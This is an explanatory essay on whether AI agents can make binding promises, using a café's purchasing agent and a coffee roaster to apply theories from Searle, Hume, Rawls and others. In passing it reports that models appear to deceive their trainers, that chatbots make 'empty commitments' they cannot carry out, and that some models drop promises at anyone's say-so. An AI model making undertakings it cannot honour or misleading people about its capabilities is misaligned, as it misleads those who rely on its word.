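# Can AI agents make binding promises and commitments?

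## What promises, commitments and obligations are

A promise is an undertaking that one party gives another to do something or not to do it. Philosophers have written about promises since antiquity, largely because a promise seems to create a duty just by being made. For most of that time, only people and organisations made promises, but AI agents now write the same kinds of sentences. An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. Businesses use agents to negotiate prices and arrange deliveries, and the people who deal with these agents have to decide how much to rely on an agent's "I will".

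Suppose a café has an agent that buys its supplies. The agent writes to a coffee roaster, "I will order 40 kg from you every month until June at £15 a kilo." That is £600 a month, which may be enough for a small roaster to buy beans ahead or turn another customer away. The roaster tells a colleague that the café's agent is committed.

The colleague could take this in four ways. Perhaps the agent has a plan and will stick to it. Perhaps it has got rid of its other options, say because its ordering tool now works with this roaster only. Perhaps it owes the roaster something. Or perhaps the café owes the roaster something, and the agent was only the means by which the café said so. (The café is the agent's principal, the party on whose behalf it acts. It may also be the operator, the business that deploys the agent and sets its instructions and tools, though a software company could fill that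 role.)

The difference between a plan and an obligation matters when April's order fails to arrive. The roaster has a grievance, rather than just bad luck, only if somebody owed the order, and in that case the roaster needs to know who owed it.

### A promise and its neighbours

Several kinds of statement sit close to a promise and use nearly the same words:

- "I'm planning to order 40 kg a month from you" reports an intention, which is a state of the speaker. Plans change, and the listener has been told no more than what the plan is today.
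- "We'll probably get through 40 kg a month" is a prediction. Events will show it to be right or wrong.
- "I will order 40 kg from you every month, you can count on it" is a promise. The speaker takes on a duty to make the statement come true.
- "You supply 40 kg a month until June and we pay £15 a kilo: agreed?" becomes a contract if the roaster says yes and the law's other requirements are met. A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce, and normally each side has both rights and duties under it.

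The agent's actual sentence, with its bare "I will", could pass for any of the first three.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), promissory duties are unusual because people take them on voluntarily and owe them only to the person who received the promise. By contrast, everyone owes everyone else a duty not to injure them, whether or not they agreed to it.

Promises are easy to confuse with predictions when the speaker is talking about its own future conduct. In *A static Theory of Promises*, the computer scientists Jan Bergstra and Mark Burgess (2008) distinguish the two by the speaker's role in the outcome. They write that assessing a prediction involves no activity by its maker, and that a prediction cannot oblige its maker to bring about what was predicted. A bad prediction may still hurt its maker's reputation. So if the café loses customers and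 orders only 25 kg in April, it has broken any promise it made to order 40 kg, whereas a forecast of 40 kg would only have been wrong.

Burgess's promise theory also uses the word "promise" far more broadly than philosophers do. In this theory, a resistor in a parts catalogue promises 500 ohms to within 5 per cent. Bergstra and Burgess see no need to ask whether a resistor can think, because its coloured bands express the promise well enough. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) likewise treats a promise as a one-sided statement of intent that implies no obligation for anybody, and contracts as agreements that parties build out of many such promises. This vocabulary suits someone configuring a network, who wants to know what each component will do. It is less useful to the roaster, who can say that the café's agent has certainly made a promise in this sense but still doesn't know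 whether anyone is obliged to order 40 kg.

### What it means to owe something to someone

The roaster hopes to be owed a directed obligation, which is a duty that one party has to a particular other party. The promisor makes the promise and the promisee receives it, but the promisee need not be the person who gains. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Munindar Singh, a computer scientist who has worked on commitments between software agents since the early 1990s, gives the example of a shipper who commits to a merchant to deliver a parcel to a customer. Singh describes the shipper's commitment as being to the merchant, even though the customer gets the parcel.

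A promisee has three powers. The roaster may demand the order when it is due. If the order does not come, the roaster may complain in a way that a passer-by who disapproves of unreliable cafés may not. The roaster may also release the promisor, who then has nothing left to perform. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described the promisee as having a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promisor's will in the matter promised.

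According to *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, the person to whom a duty is owed can do more than complain. That person is also the proper recipient of apology and redress, and has the power to forgive. The essay argues that a duty's being owed to someone adds just this: it makes possible a kind of repair, through recognising the person wronged, that would otherwise be lost. If that is right, anyone who says that an AI agent owes the roaster something should be able to say what an apology from the agent would amount to.

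The philosopher Joseph Raz held that a promisee can release the promisor from a moral duty at any time and at their complete discretion. English contract law is stricter. Sakharova (2024), in *(Mis)Understanding Correlativity in Contractual Relations*, argues that a contracting party has no true power to end the other side's duty alone, and points out that a binding release needs either consideration (something given in return) or a formal deed. Her argument covers contracts but not the morality of promising, so a roaster who writes "don't worry about May" may have ended a moral duty but not a legal one.

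In the simulated workplace chats of *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), smaller language models kept promises even after the promisee had released them, while larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped promises when anyone directly told them they could. The paper concludes that standing, not rank, should decide who may release a promise, so the café's manager, however senior, cannot release the agent from a promise made to the roaster.

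### Three uses of the word "commitment"

"Commitment" is the word that causes most of the confusion, because three literatures use it for different things.

In artificial intelligence it first meant persistence. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out to specify how an agent should balance its beliefs, goals and intentions, and they defined an agent's commitment to a goal by the conditions under which the agent may drop it. A short online summary of the theory, *Cohen and Levesque*, gives the definition of what they call a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that some condition *p* should hold if:

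1. it has the goal that *p* eventually becomes true, and believes that *p* is not true now; and
2. before dropping the goal, it must come to believe either that *p* has been achieved or that *p* never will be.

An intention to act is thus a persistent goal of coming to believe that one is about to do something and then doing it. Suppose an agent intends to place a café's April order with a particular roaster. Even if it finds a cheaper roaster, it may drop this goal only once the order is in or it concludes that the order is impossible, for instance because the roaster has closed. But Cohen and Levesque also allow for intentions that an agent adopts relative to other beliefs and goals, so an intention to order from this roaster *because it is the cheapest* may lapse when the roaster stops being the cheapest. The roaster has no say in either case, and the agent can have the intention without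 telling anyone.

In bargaining theory, commitment means deliberately giving up options. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), describes the tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go above $16,000" has little effect, because the seller knows it is false. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he won't pay it, and a seller who has seen the bet knows the choice is $16,000 or no sale. Using an employee whose instructions can't be changed has the same effect, and the café's agent is much like that employee. If its payment tool rejects anything above £15 a kilo, and the roaster knows this, haggling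 for £16 is pointless.

Schelling distinguished this tactic from promising. The tactic works only if the other side has no power to release the one who is bound. (The bet is weak for this reason, since the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to call it off.) A promise, by contrast, is a commitment *to* the other side, and bargainers need one whenever an agreement leaves somebody with a reason to cheat. He remarked that a corporation's "right" to be sued is the power to make a promise. A corporation that could not be sued would struggle to borrow money, because lenders could not hold it to repayment.

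In the remaining use, a commitment is a debt, though not necessarily of money. Researchers on multiagent systems, in which several independent programs deal with one another, needed a way to describe what one program could expect of another without looking inside it. Cristiano Castelfranchi argued that relations between agents cannot be fully explained by what each agent has in mind. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, treats a commitment as something a debtor owes a creditor within a group whose norms settle disputes between them.

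Singh gives a good reason not to define a commitment by what both parties believe and intend. Someone who offers to sell a camera with no intention of selling has still made the offer, and the buyer can still complain. Earlier researchers had tried to define commitments using mutual belief, in which each party believes that the agent will order, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. But programs that exchange messages with unpredictable delays cannot in general reach mutual belief, because neither side can be sure that its last message arrived.

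Castelfranchi and Singh disagree about whether the creditor has to accept a commitment. Castelfranchi held that a commitment exists only once the creditor accepts it, because otherwise a bully could "commit" to harming someone. Singh thinks the debtor's word is enough. For example, a professor who posts a letter offering a student a job is committed from then on, whatever the student does with it. Castelfranchi seems right about the bully, since nobody would say that a bully owes his victim a beating. But the café's case is much closer to the letter, and there Singh seems right.

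This notion of commitment doesn't fully capture moral obligation. In Singh's account, a debtor can cancel a commitment at will, and the surrounding group decides whether to impose a penalty. A marketplace might excuse a seller whose factory was destroyed by a tsunami but punish one who had merely found a better price. Singh also says that obligations carry a moral connotation that commitments lack. So a program can correctly record that the café's agent has a commitment to the roaster without settling whether the agent is morally obliged to keep it.

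Any of the three can exist without the others. Singh gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. It has a commitment to every passenger, but it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. His other example is a trustworthy friend who promises a lift to the airport and forgets. The friend still owes the lift but no longer plans to give it. An agent that privately notes "use this roaster until June" has a plan but doesn't owe anyone anything. The £15 limit in the payment tool removes an option whether or not the agent plans to buy any coffee. The roaster would want an agent that owes the orders, intends to place them and cannot easily back out.

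### How a language-model agent runs

What could hold a plan or a debt in an AI agent depends on how the agent is built. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, fixed by training. A computer uses the weights to work out what is likely to come next in a given text, and builds a reply piece by piece. The model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. The window has a limited length and typically holds the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any actions. Tools are functions, such as sending an email or placing an order, that the surrounding program carries out when the model's output includes a request for them. Many agents can also save notes for later in a memory store, which is a file or database.

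Suppose the roaster's enquiry arrives on 3 March. The program puts it into the context window with the café's instructions, and the model outputs a request for a stock check. The program runs the check and adds the result, and the model generates its sentence about 40 kg a month. After that, no process is running for this café, though the model's weights still exist and may be serving thousands of other customers.

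Nothing happens on 1 April unless a message or a scheduler, which is a program that starts jobs at set times, starts a new run. Even then, the March promise has no effect unless the context window includes the old conversation or a stored note of the promise. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, observe that businesses give their models descriptions of the tools but almost never tell the models whether they will run again. A chatbot may therefore say "I will remind you tomorrow" when it will not run tomorrow unless the user happens to write. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment, a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out.

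Inactivity alone proves little about whether an AI agent has an obligation, since people still owe rent while they are asleep. But a sleeping tenant wakes up as the same person and usually remembers the lease. We need to check whether both are true of an agent when it becomes active again.

### The order of the questions

Someone in the roaster's position does best to take the questions in the following order, because the later ones are hard to state clearly until the earlier ones have some answer. Answering "no" to an early question does not always settle the later ones. For example, the café might owe the roaster the orders even if its agent is not the sort of thing that can promise.

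1. Did the agent's words make a promise at all, or only a forecast or a report of a plan?
2. If they made one, does it bind, and on what theory of why promises bind?
3. Who answers for it if it fails, morally and in law: the agent, the café, the operator or nobody?
4. Which system made the promise, and does that system still exist when performance falls due?
5. Can the agent do what it said, and does it keep track of having said it?
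6. Will it still do so when breaking its word pays better?
7. Given all this, how many beans should the roaster buy ahead?

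## Telling whether an agent has made a promise

Someone can say the words of a promise without making one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of somebody who mumbles "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep, and who has promised nothing. Philosophers use the term "speech act" for what a speaker does in saying something, such as asking, warning or asserting. They call a speech act "commissive" if it commits the speaker to doing something, and promises are the standard example. The sleeper produces words but performs no speech act, and sceptics about AI think much the same is true of the café's agent.

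### Searle's conditions

The philosopher John Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, set out nine conditions that together make an utterance a sincere promise. He was describing full, explicit promises, and warned that ordinary usage is looser than any such list. Some of the conditions only require that the two parties share a language and know what they are doing, that nobody is joking, acting or under threat, and that the sentence is one the language provides for promising. (Searle's wording is "conscious of what they are doing", so anyone who thinks a machine would need consciousness to promise can already object here.) The other conditions are more informative about what a promise is.

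A promise has to be about something the speaker will do. April's order was still in the future when the agent wrote its message, and Searle allows promises to do something repeatedly. It is less clear whether the speaker would be the one acting, because "I" could mean the agent or the café. Searle held that nobody can promise that someone else will act, though one can promise to see to it that they do. The agent submits orders, but the café pays for them. So if "I" means the agent, the most it could promise is to submit the orders, or to see to it that the café pays. If "I" means the café, this problem doesn't arise, but the café is then making the promise, not the agent.

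The hearer also has to want the thing done, and the speaker has to believe this. Otherwise the statement is a warning or a threat, as when a teacher "promises" to fail a lazy student. Both conditions are probably met here, because the roaster had asked for the café's business and the enquiry was in the context window when the model generated its reply. Searle adds that a promise needs a point, so it shouldn't be obvious to both sides that the speaker would do the thing anyway. If the café had bought 40 kg a month for ten years, the agent's sentence would be closer to a reminder.

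Searle thought that anyone who intends to do something must believe it possible, so his list has no separate condition for ability. A sincere promise requires the belief, but not the ability itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker can't promise something that both parties can plainly see the speaker cannot do. The chatbot's empty commitment, "I will remind you tomorrow", may still be a promise, because the customer doesn't know that nothing will run tomorrow. Similarly, someone who promises a lift without knowing that their car has been stolen has still made a promise.

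The next condition is sincerity, meaning that the speaker intends to do what the promise describes. We would look for a person's intention in their plans, and for the agent's in anything that would steer its later runs, such as a stored note or a scheduled job. If the agent left neither on 3 March, no intention about April's order remained in the system after the run ended, whatever happened in the model while it generated the sentence.

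Searle's remaining requirement, which he called the essential condition, is that the speaker must intend the utterance to place them under an obligation. In his view, anyone who could prove they lacked this intention would prove they had made no promise. His example is Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character whose landlady mistakenly believes he has proposed to her. On Searle's account, the speaker also intends the hearer to recognise this intention from the conventional meaning of the words.

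So the café's sentence does well on the conditions about its content and its hearer. The doubts are nearly all about the speaker's mind.

### What insincere promises show

Suppose a swindler borrows £500, promises to repay it on Friday and plans to be abroad by Thursday. He has still promised, and the lender can hold him to it. Searle therefore relaxed the sincerity condition. The speaker need not intend to perform, but must take responsibility for intending to, which is why "I promise to do it but I don't intend to" sounds absurd. So the café couldn't get out of the promise by showing that the agent's logs contain no plan to order in April.

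*Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?* (Ogleznev 2019) argues that a speaker who doesn't intend to keep a promise hasn't made one. This seems hard to accept, because a swindler who never meant to repay a loan could then tell the lender that he was lying and so never promised anything.

The swindler, who is bound by a promise he never meant to keep, gives only limited support to the case that AI agents can promise. According to *A simple theory of promising* (Owens 2006), an insincere promisor deceives by taking on an obligation that he doesn't mean to discharge. The swindler doesn't intend to repay, but he does intend to take on the debt, and he knows what a debt is. He could also have been honest. An agent that can't form intentions of any kind is more like someone talking in his sleep. The argument from insincerity therefore answers the objection that the agent never meant to order,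 but not the objection that it can't mean anything.

One way around this is to stop asking about the speaker's mind. Owens reports that Patrick Atiyah, a scholar of contract law, considered a promise valid whenever others can reasonably take the promisor's behavior to show an intention to be bound. The agent's sentence would easily meet that test. Owens objects with the case of a man who believes he is at a wedding rehearsal, with an old flame standing in for his bride, when the ceremony is actually real. He has done everything that a man binding himself would do, yet he surely has no duty to give up marrying the woman he loves.

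The example is convincing, but Owens says the verdict is especially obvious because the man wasn't negligent. A café that lets a program send purchasing messages in its name, and never checks what they commit it to, has a much weaker excuse. Atiyah's view therefore looks more plausible for business messages than for weddings.

### Can a language model perform speech acts at all?

Most of the literature on this question is about assertion, but it is still relevant to the roaster's problem because a system that can't perform any speech acts can't promise.

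Many people hesitate to say that machines have intentions, and some intentions seem bound up with conscious experience, such as imagery and inner speech. In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) therefore follow the philosopher David Armstrong in requiring only objectives, which a system could have without being conscious. To have an objective, a system must represent how the world should be ("The marble should be put in the bowl") and treat this as something to bring about. In this example, it must also be able to tell marbles from dice and infer that a marble in the bowl is not in the cup.

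Green and Michel compare two imaginary traffic systems. Traffic I photographs speeding cars and posts letters demanding €50. It conveys information but has no objectives, so they doubt that it asserts anything. RobotCop patrols the hard shoulder, asks drivers to explain themselves and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to €20. They think the best explanation of its behaviour includes beliefs and objectives, and conclude that it can warn and assert on behalf of the police. Their conclusion is about machines that engineers could build, and they did not know of any that existed.

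The café's agent, which checks stock and haggles over prices, looks much more like RobotCop than Traffic I. However, what RobotCop says falls under commitments the police already have, because the department has already decided that speeders must pay. A promise to buy coffee until June creates a new commitment. The argument covers that promise only if the café had already decided to commit itself or had left that decision to the agent.

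Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, accepts the change from intentions to objectives and argues that language models still fall short. The argument goes as follows:

1. Language models learn statistical associations, and these don't reveal what causes what. In church records from Murcia in Spain, rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. Droughts explain both, since they lead people to pray and tend to end in rain. But someone who knew only the correlation couldn't rule out that prayer brings rain. Tiehen follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in holding that a system can't learn causes from such data unless it starts with some causal assumptions, which standard models lack.
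2. Understanding minds means having a causal theory of them, for example that beliefs and desires together produce actions. A model with no grasp of causes therefore has no concept of belief.
3. Performing a speech act means aiming to affect a hearer's mind by getting the hearer to recognise that very aim. A model with no concept of belief can't aim at this.

Tiehen applies the conclusion to commissives as well as assertions.

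One objection to Tiehen is that models do well on tests of reasoning about minds. He cites a study in which GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of sixth-order questions ("I know that you believe that I want you to imagine..."), against 82% for humans. He responds that a model could do this by learning how words such as "believe" and "want" occur together. If models really understood minds, he argues, they would use that understanding constantly, to lie, plead and threaten. He concedes that regular lying or blackmail in pursuit of a goal would be far better evidence than any test score, and accepts that experiments in which models appear to deceive their trainers are relevant. His case therefore depends on how models continue to behave. A negotiating agent is a good test case, because it benefits from guessing what the roaster believes about rival suppliers.

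The first step also seems doubtful for agents, because Pearl's point is about systems that only observe. Developers now also train agents by letting them act and rewarding what works, which is closer to running experiments. On the last step, Tiehen acknowledges that some theories of speech acts don't require the speaker to think about minds. In one such theory, an assertion simply expresses the speaker's belief.

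In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that present-day language models can't make assertions. Assertion, in Almotahari's sense, passes on knowledge cooperatively, which requires each speaker to be disposed to give proper weight to the other's conversational goals, such as getting an answer to a question. Almotahari calls this disposition "discursive respect". Within a joint activity, anyone who receives such respect owes it in return, and is "mooching" if they don't give it. But nobody owes it to present-day language models, so the models can't be showing it to us. Almotahari thinks that arguing instead from the models' missing beliefs and intentions would win little more than a dispute over words, since a defender of the models could call their output "quasi-assertion" and add that it informs people just as well.

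This argument will persuade only people who already think we owe the models nothing. Someone impressed by how closely a model attends to their questions could reverse the reasoning and conclude from that attention that they owe the model some respect.

Two other positions are attempted compromises between the two sides. Mallory (2023) defends fictionalism, the view that talking to a chatbot is make-believe and the chatbot is a prop, like a cardboard box that children treat as a fire engine. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, object that this treats chatbots as equivalent to calculators, when chatbots are closer to human speakers in substance as well as in appearance. Fictionalism would also be a problem for the roaster, because a promise made in make-believe doesn't oblige anyone to buy real coffee.

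Williams and Bayne call chatbots "proto-asserters". They compare them to a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!", and who isn't quite asserting anything but isn't just making noise either. Chatbots likewise meet some of the requirements for assertion. They defend and retract what they have written, and researchers have found directions in some models' internal activity that track whether a statement is true. Shifting the activity along these directions made the models treat false statements as true. Chatbots meet other requirements only partly or not at all, such as Butlin and Viebahn's condition that a speaker have something to lose when its credibility suffers.

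Green and Michel doubt that anything can be a speech act "in part". Williams and Bayne seem to be right that something can be partly an assertion, since the abilities involved do come in degrees. Partial promises are harder to make sense of. A half-formed assertion can still be useful evidence, but the roaster needs to know whether there is a duty to order 40 kg, and it is unclear what a proto-duty would be.

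In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens argues that people can no longer tell whether a human wrote the email that makes them a promise. If only human authors can promise, nobody can safely treat an emailed promise as one. Cousens would rather give up the requirement of speaker intention and ground a speech act in what it adds to the "conversational score", roughly the running record of where a conversation stands. The drawback is that people, too, might perform speech acts without intending to.

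### From asserting to promising

Some of this debate also applies to promises. A model that understands nothing, or can't aim to affect a hearer's mind, can neither assert nor promise. Marsili, in *Lying by promising*, argues that saying "I promise that I will order" can also count as asserting that I will order. A model that can't assert would fail at that part of a promise, but it might still be able to take on the obligation.

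Almotahari's argument applies less well to promises, because it is about passing on knowledge. Owens argues that promises exist mainly to give the promisee authority over what the promisor does. If Owens is right, a system that cannot inform in Almotahari's sense might still be able to promise.

The case for machine assertion doesn't transfer easily to promises either. It rests partly on the fact that developers train chatbots to be accurate, which gives their sentences the function of matching the world. A promise is meant to make the world match the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down whatever he buys. The two lists end up identical, but if they differ from what is in the trolley, the detective should correct his list and the shopper should change his shopping. The agent's "40 kg every month"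 is meant to work like the shopper's list, but training a model to describe things accurately doesn't give it the function of making conduct in April match what was said in March.

Asserting and promising also differ in when a speaker can retract. A chatbot's readiness to retract counts in its favour as an asserter, since a good asserter withdraws a claim that turns out to be unsupported. But a promisor who withdraws as soon as someone raises a difficulty misunderstands promising, because only the promisee can release them from the promise.

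### Sorting what agents write

The roaster can make progress without settling any of this, because much of what agents write isn't a promise on anybody's theory.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Usual misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | "I will order 40 kg from you every month until June. You can plan on it." | Hearing more than the words cover, such as a promise to buy from nobody else |
| Offer | "We would take 40 kg a month at £15 if you can deliver on Mondays." | Treating the deal as done before anyone has accepted |
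| Forecast | "The café will probably use about 40 kg a month this spring." | Treating expected demand as an order |
| Capability statement | "I can place repeat orders every month." | Reading "can" as "will", or assuming that the agent has described its own tools correctly |
| Narration of the current step | "I'll set up the monthly order now." | Taking it as an undertaking for later months, or as proof that the step succeeded |

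Narration is the kind of statement most characteristic of agents. An agent often announces its next tool request with "I will", and the announcement is out of date a few seconds later, so the roaster should look for the order confirmation instead.

A forecast can be useful even when it isn't a promise, because the person making it takes on some duties. Owens gives the example of someone whose friend is hiring a coach for a demonstration, and who tells the friend he will probably come. He has no duty to go, but he must not mislead the friend, he needs reasonable grounds for his prediction, and he should warn the friend if he becomes unlikely to go. People can take on these duties without meaning to, but Owens thinks they can't make a promise unintentionally.

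Owens also supplies a useful test. A speaker can announce a firm decision and add "but I'm not promising". The listener may still sensibly rely on the announcement, but the speaker has no obligation to perform. So the roaster can ask, "Is that a firm commitment to June, or your current plan?" If the agent replies "current plan", it has not promised. The reply "firm commitment" is clear, but a model may give it because it is the agreeable answer, so the roaster should also ask the café to confirm.

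Politeness can also make it hard to tell whether an agent has made a promise. Ogleznev describes research by the linguist Inge Egner on "polite non-binding promises" in some West African cultures, including Koma culture in rural Ghana. A guest says "I will come to the ceremony" because refusing would be hurtful, and both sides understand that the guest may not come. A support agent's "I'll make sure this never happens again" may be becoming a similar courtesy. But Egner's speakers rely on a shared convention, which a roaster dealing with the café's agent for the first time doesn't have.

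The café's sentence gives a quantity, a price and an end date in reply to a business enquiry. It is too specific to be a forecast, and it is about events too far ahead to be narration. The roaster should read it as a promise or, if nobody had mentioned £15 before, as an offer it has yet to accept.

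## Testing the promise by social rules and institutional facts

Suppose the café's sentence is a promise. Some theories hold that promises bind because a social practice attaches duties to certain words, much as the rules of football make a ball crossing the line count as a goal. These theories seem to make it easier for AI agents to make binding promises, because much of what makes a promise binding would lie outside the promisor's mind.

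The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two claims that theories of promising as a social practice can make. One is that promises could not exist without the practice, just as home runs could not exist without baseball. The other is that a promisor's duty comes from the practice, for instance from a duty to uphold it. A theory can accept either claim without the other, so a community might count an AI agent's words as a promise without making clear why the agent should keep it.

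### Hume's form of words

The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise* of 1739–40, that people invented promises. He found no act of mind that "I promise" could express and that would create a duty by itself. A resolution alone never obliges anyone, and a promisor doesn't need to want to perform, since people promise things they openly dread. A promisor can't will the future action either, because the will affects only the present. The remaining possibility is that the promisor wills the obligation, but Hume thought obligations depend on feelings of approval and disapproval, which nobody can change at will.

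His own explanation starts with two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither trusts the other to return the favour, so both lose their harvests. People solve this by settling on a form of words. Whoever says "I promise" expresses a resolution and also accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if they fail. Self-interest therefore gives people their first reason to keep promises, and moral feeling comes later, with the help of education and politicians.

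The roaster, who must buy beans before the café pays for them, is in much the same position as the first farmer. But Hume's penalty only works on someone who can suffer it. If April's order never arrives, the roaster will stop trusting the café, and the café will care. The roaster may stop trusting the agent too, but it isn't obvious that the agent loses anything. So the self-interested part of Hume's theory gives the café, but perhaps not the agent, a reason to keep the promise.

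Like Searle, Hume held that an insincere promisor is bound, but not someone who uses an expression without knowing its meaning and without intending to bind himself. Anyone who thinks language models understand nothing can therefore accept Hume's whole account of promising and still deny that an AI agent is bound.

### Rawls on practices and fairness

Rawls's *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) makes the comparison with games more exact. Someone who runs across a field and slides into a bag can be stealing a base only if they are playing baseball. Likewise, saying "I promise" makes a promise only where the practice of promising already exists.

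Rules of this kind differ from rules of thumb, which people may set aside in unusual cases. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole this time doesn't understand what baseball is. Rawls thought that if someone broke a promise and said only that breaking it was best on the whole, we would similarly wonder whether they knew what "I promise" meant. The practice allows some excuses, and one may be that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences. But a general appeal to what is best isn't an excuse, because the point of promising is to give up the freedom to act on that basis so that other people can plan.

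Suppose that in April a rival roaster offers the same coffee at £13 a kilo, which would save the café £80 a month. If the agent switches and explains that it did so to minimise costs, the original roaster can tell that it was treating its promise as a rule of thumb. If its instructions are to find the cheapest supplier each month, there is reason to doubt that it ever took part in the practice of promising.

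Rawls was clear that describing a practice doesn't show that anyone should accept it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, he supplied a moral reason, the principle of fairness. It requires people to do their part in an institution if the institution is just and they have either voluntarily accepted its benefits or used it to further their own interests. A promisor who gains someone's trust and then doesn't perform is free-riding on everybody who keeps their word.

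The café meets the second condition. It got a fixed price and a supply until June, and a sentence was enough to secure them only because people generally keep promises. It is much less clear what the agent got. It doesn't drink coffee or keep the savings, and unless it has interests of its own, it can't have used the practice of promising to further them. So even if everyone agreed that the agent had made a promise, Rawls's principle would place the duty on the café. This is probably the most useful result for the roaster in this family of theories.

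### Searle's formula

Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, describes a community that builds a wall around its dwellings, which keeps people out because it is hard to climb. The wall decays into a line of stones, which people still don't cross, but only because they accept it as a boundary. Searle calls a function that depends on this kind of acceptance a status function, and he writes the general rule behind it as "X counts as Y in context C".

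The formula can be applied to its own results. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering that sentence counts as making a promise, and making that promise counts as undertaking a contract. Each status usually brings what Searle calls deontic powers, which include rights, duties and permissions. A fact that depends on acceptance in this way is an institutional fact. It can still be objective, so anyone who thinks a twenty-dollar bill isn't money is wrong.

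To run the test on the café's agent, the roaster first needs to know which rule is supposed to apply. Norris (2022), in *On the Ontology of Promises and Promissory Obligations*, borrows a helpful distinction from the philosopher Brian Epstein. It is one thing to ask what made this utterance a promise, and another to ask what made that sort of utterance enough. The answer to the first question might be that the agent sent a message naming a quantity, a price and an end date. The answer to the second has to be something about what people accept, and there are two rules they might accept:

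- In trade, a message like this from a business's agent counts as the *business's* promise.
- In trade, a message like this from a business's agent counts as the *agent's own* promise.

Most traders probably accept something like the rule about the business. Someone who receives an automatic booking confirmation thinks the hotel, not the booking software, owes them a room. Whether a court would agree is a separate question. The rule about the agent has far less support. Traders have no settled view of what an agent could pay with, or of what it would mean to hold a debt against it. The roaster's remark that "the agent is committed" doesn't create the rule, because a rule needs collective acceptance and the remark is only one person's opinion.

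A small group can sometimes do without a general rule. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle imagines people who say that they had better not decide anything until Sally arrives. By treating Sally as the boss they make her the boss, though they have no procedure for appointing one. The café and the roaster could similarly agree that the agent's word will count as the agent's own promise. However, people outside the agreement may not recognise that status. Searle cites the economist Hernando de Soto's example of people in poorer countries who hold land without title deeds. Their neighbours recognise the land as theirs, but no bank will lend against it. An obligation that only the café and the roaster recognise would be similarly useless to the roaster's bank.

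### Whether the agent has to understand the rule

Most things with a status function, such as stones that serve as a boundary, understand nothing. So it might seem that the agent needn't understand promising, as long as the people around it do.

But statuses differ in what they require of their holders. Searle contrasts money with a driving licence. A banknote gets all its purchasing power from people's acceptance of it. A licence authorises people to do something they can already do, so an examiner first checks that they can drive. Being a promisor seems closer to holding a licence, because if acceptance were enough, a recorded message could be a promisor too. We accept people's promises because we expect them to know what they have undertaken and to act on it, so adults give more weight to a child's promises as the child grows up.

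Searle's example of a dog watching football bears on how much the agent must understand. The dog can see a man carry a ball across a line, but it can't see a touchdown. Even if someone trained it to bark at every crossing, it would still be responding to a man and a line. Searle thinks the dog can't represent the crossing as having the further status of a touchdown, because that requires language or something like it.

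Unlike the dog, a language model can use language. It can usually explain the difference between a promise and a joke, and list the excuses that people accept. A sceptic will reply that these explanations no more show an ability to promise than the dog's bark does. A fairer test is whether the agent handles the duty correctly. In the simulated workplace chats described earlier, neither the smaller nor the larger models reliably treated release from a promise as the promisee's decision.

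### Reasons that don't depend on desires

In Searle's theory, an obligation works by giving people a reason to act regardless of what they want. His example in *Human Social Reality and Language* is a lecture he has promised to give. When he wakes up, he may feel like staying in bed or visiting a museum, but he still has a reason to give the lecture. If he comes to want to give it, that is because he recognises the obligation.

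Something in the café's system would have to play this part in April, when the instructions favour low prices and the rival is offering £13. A payment tool that works only with the original roaster wouldn't qualify, because it removes the alternative without giving a reason to reject it. A stored note reading "40 kg a month owed to the roaster until June" comes closer, if the model also tends, through training, to treat such notes as settling the matter. The order would then go through because of the promise, despite the cheaper offer. The orders should also stop if the roaster releases the café from the promise, since an agent that kept placing them would be acting out of habit rather than anything like a recognised obligation.

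Training alone shouldn't disqualify a model from making promises if education doesn't disqualify people. Hume thought that people have no natural inclination to keep promises, and that education helps to give them one. So a model's tendency to keep promises shouldn't be dismissed as just one more preference only because it was trained.

It is harder to tell whether the model recognises a reason or only behaves as though it did. Searle would surely have said that it only behaves that way, since *Intentions, Promises, and Obligations* (Zaibert and Smith, 2012) lists "the very idea of artificial intelligence" among the things he campaigned against. But his theory leaves a gap about motivation even for people. *Searle's Foole* argues that nobody can explain how social practices come about without explaining what motivates people, and that Searle deliberately gives motivation no special place.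 The roaster could therefore establish that everyone accepts the obligation and still not know whether anything will make the agent act on it.

### The comparison with corporations

Corporations seem to show that a promisor needs no understanding of its own, because they make promises every day but have no minds. According to Searle, people create a corporation by declaring that it exists, not by turning a building or a group of employees into one. The law treats this "fictitious person" as able to make contracts and run up debts, which its officers and shareholders don't have to pay themselves.

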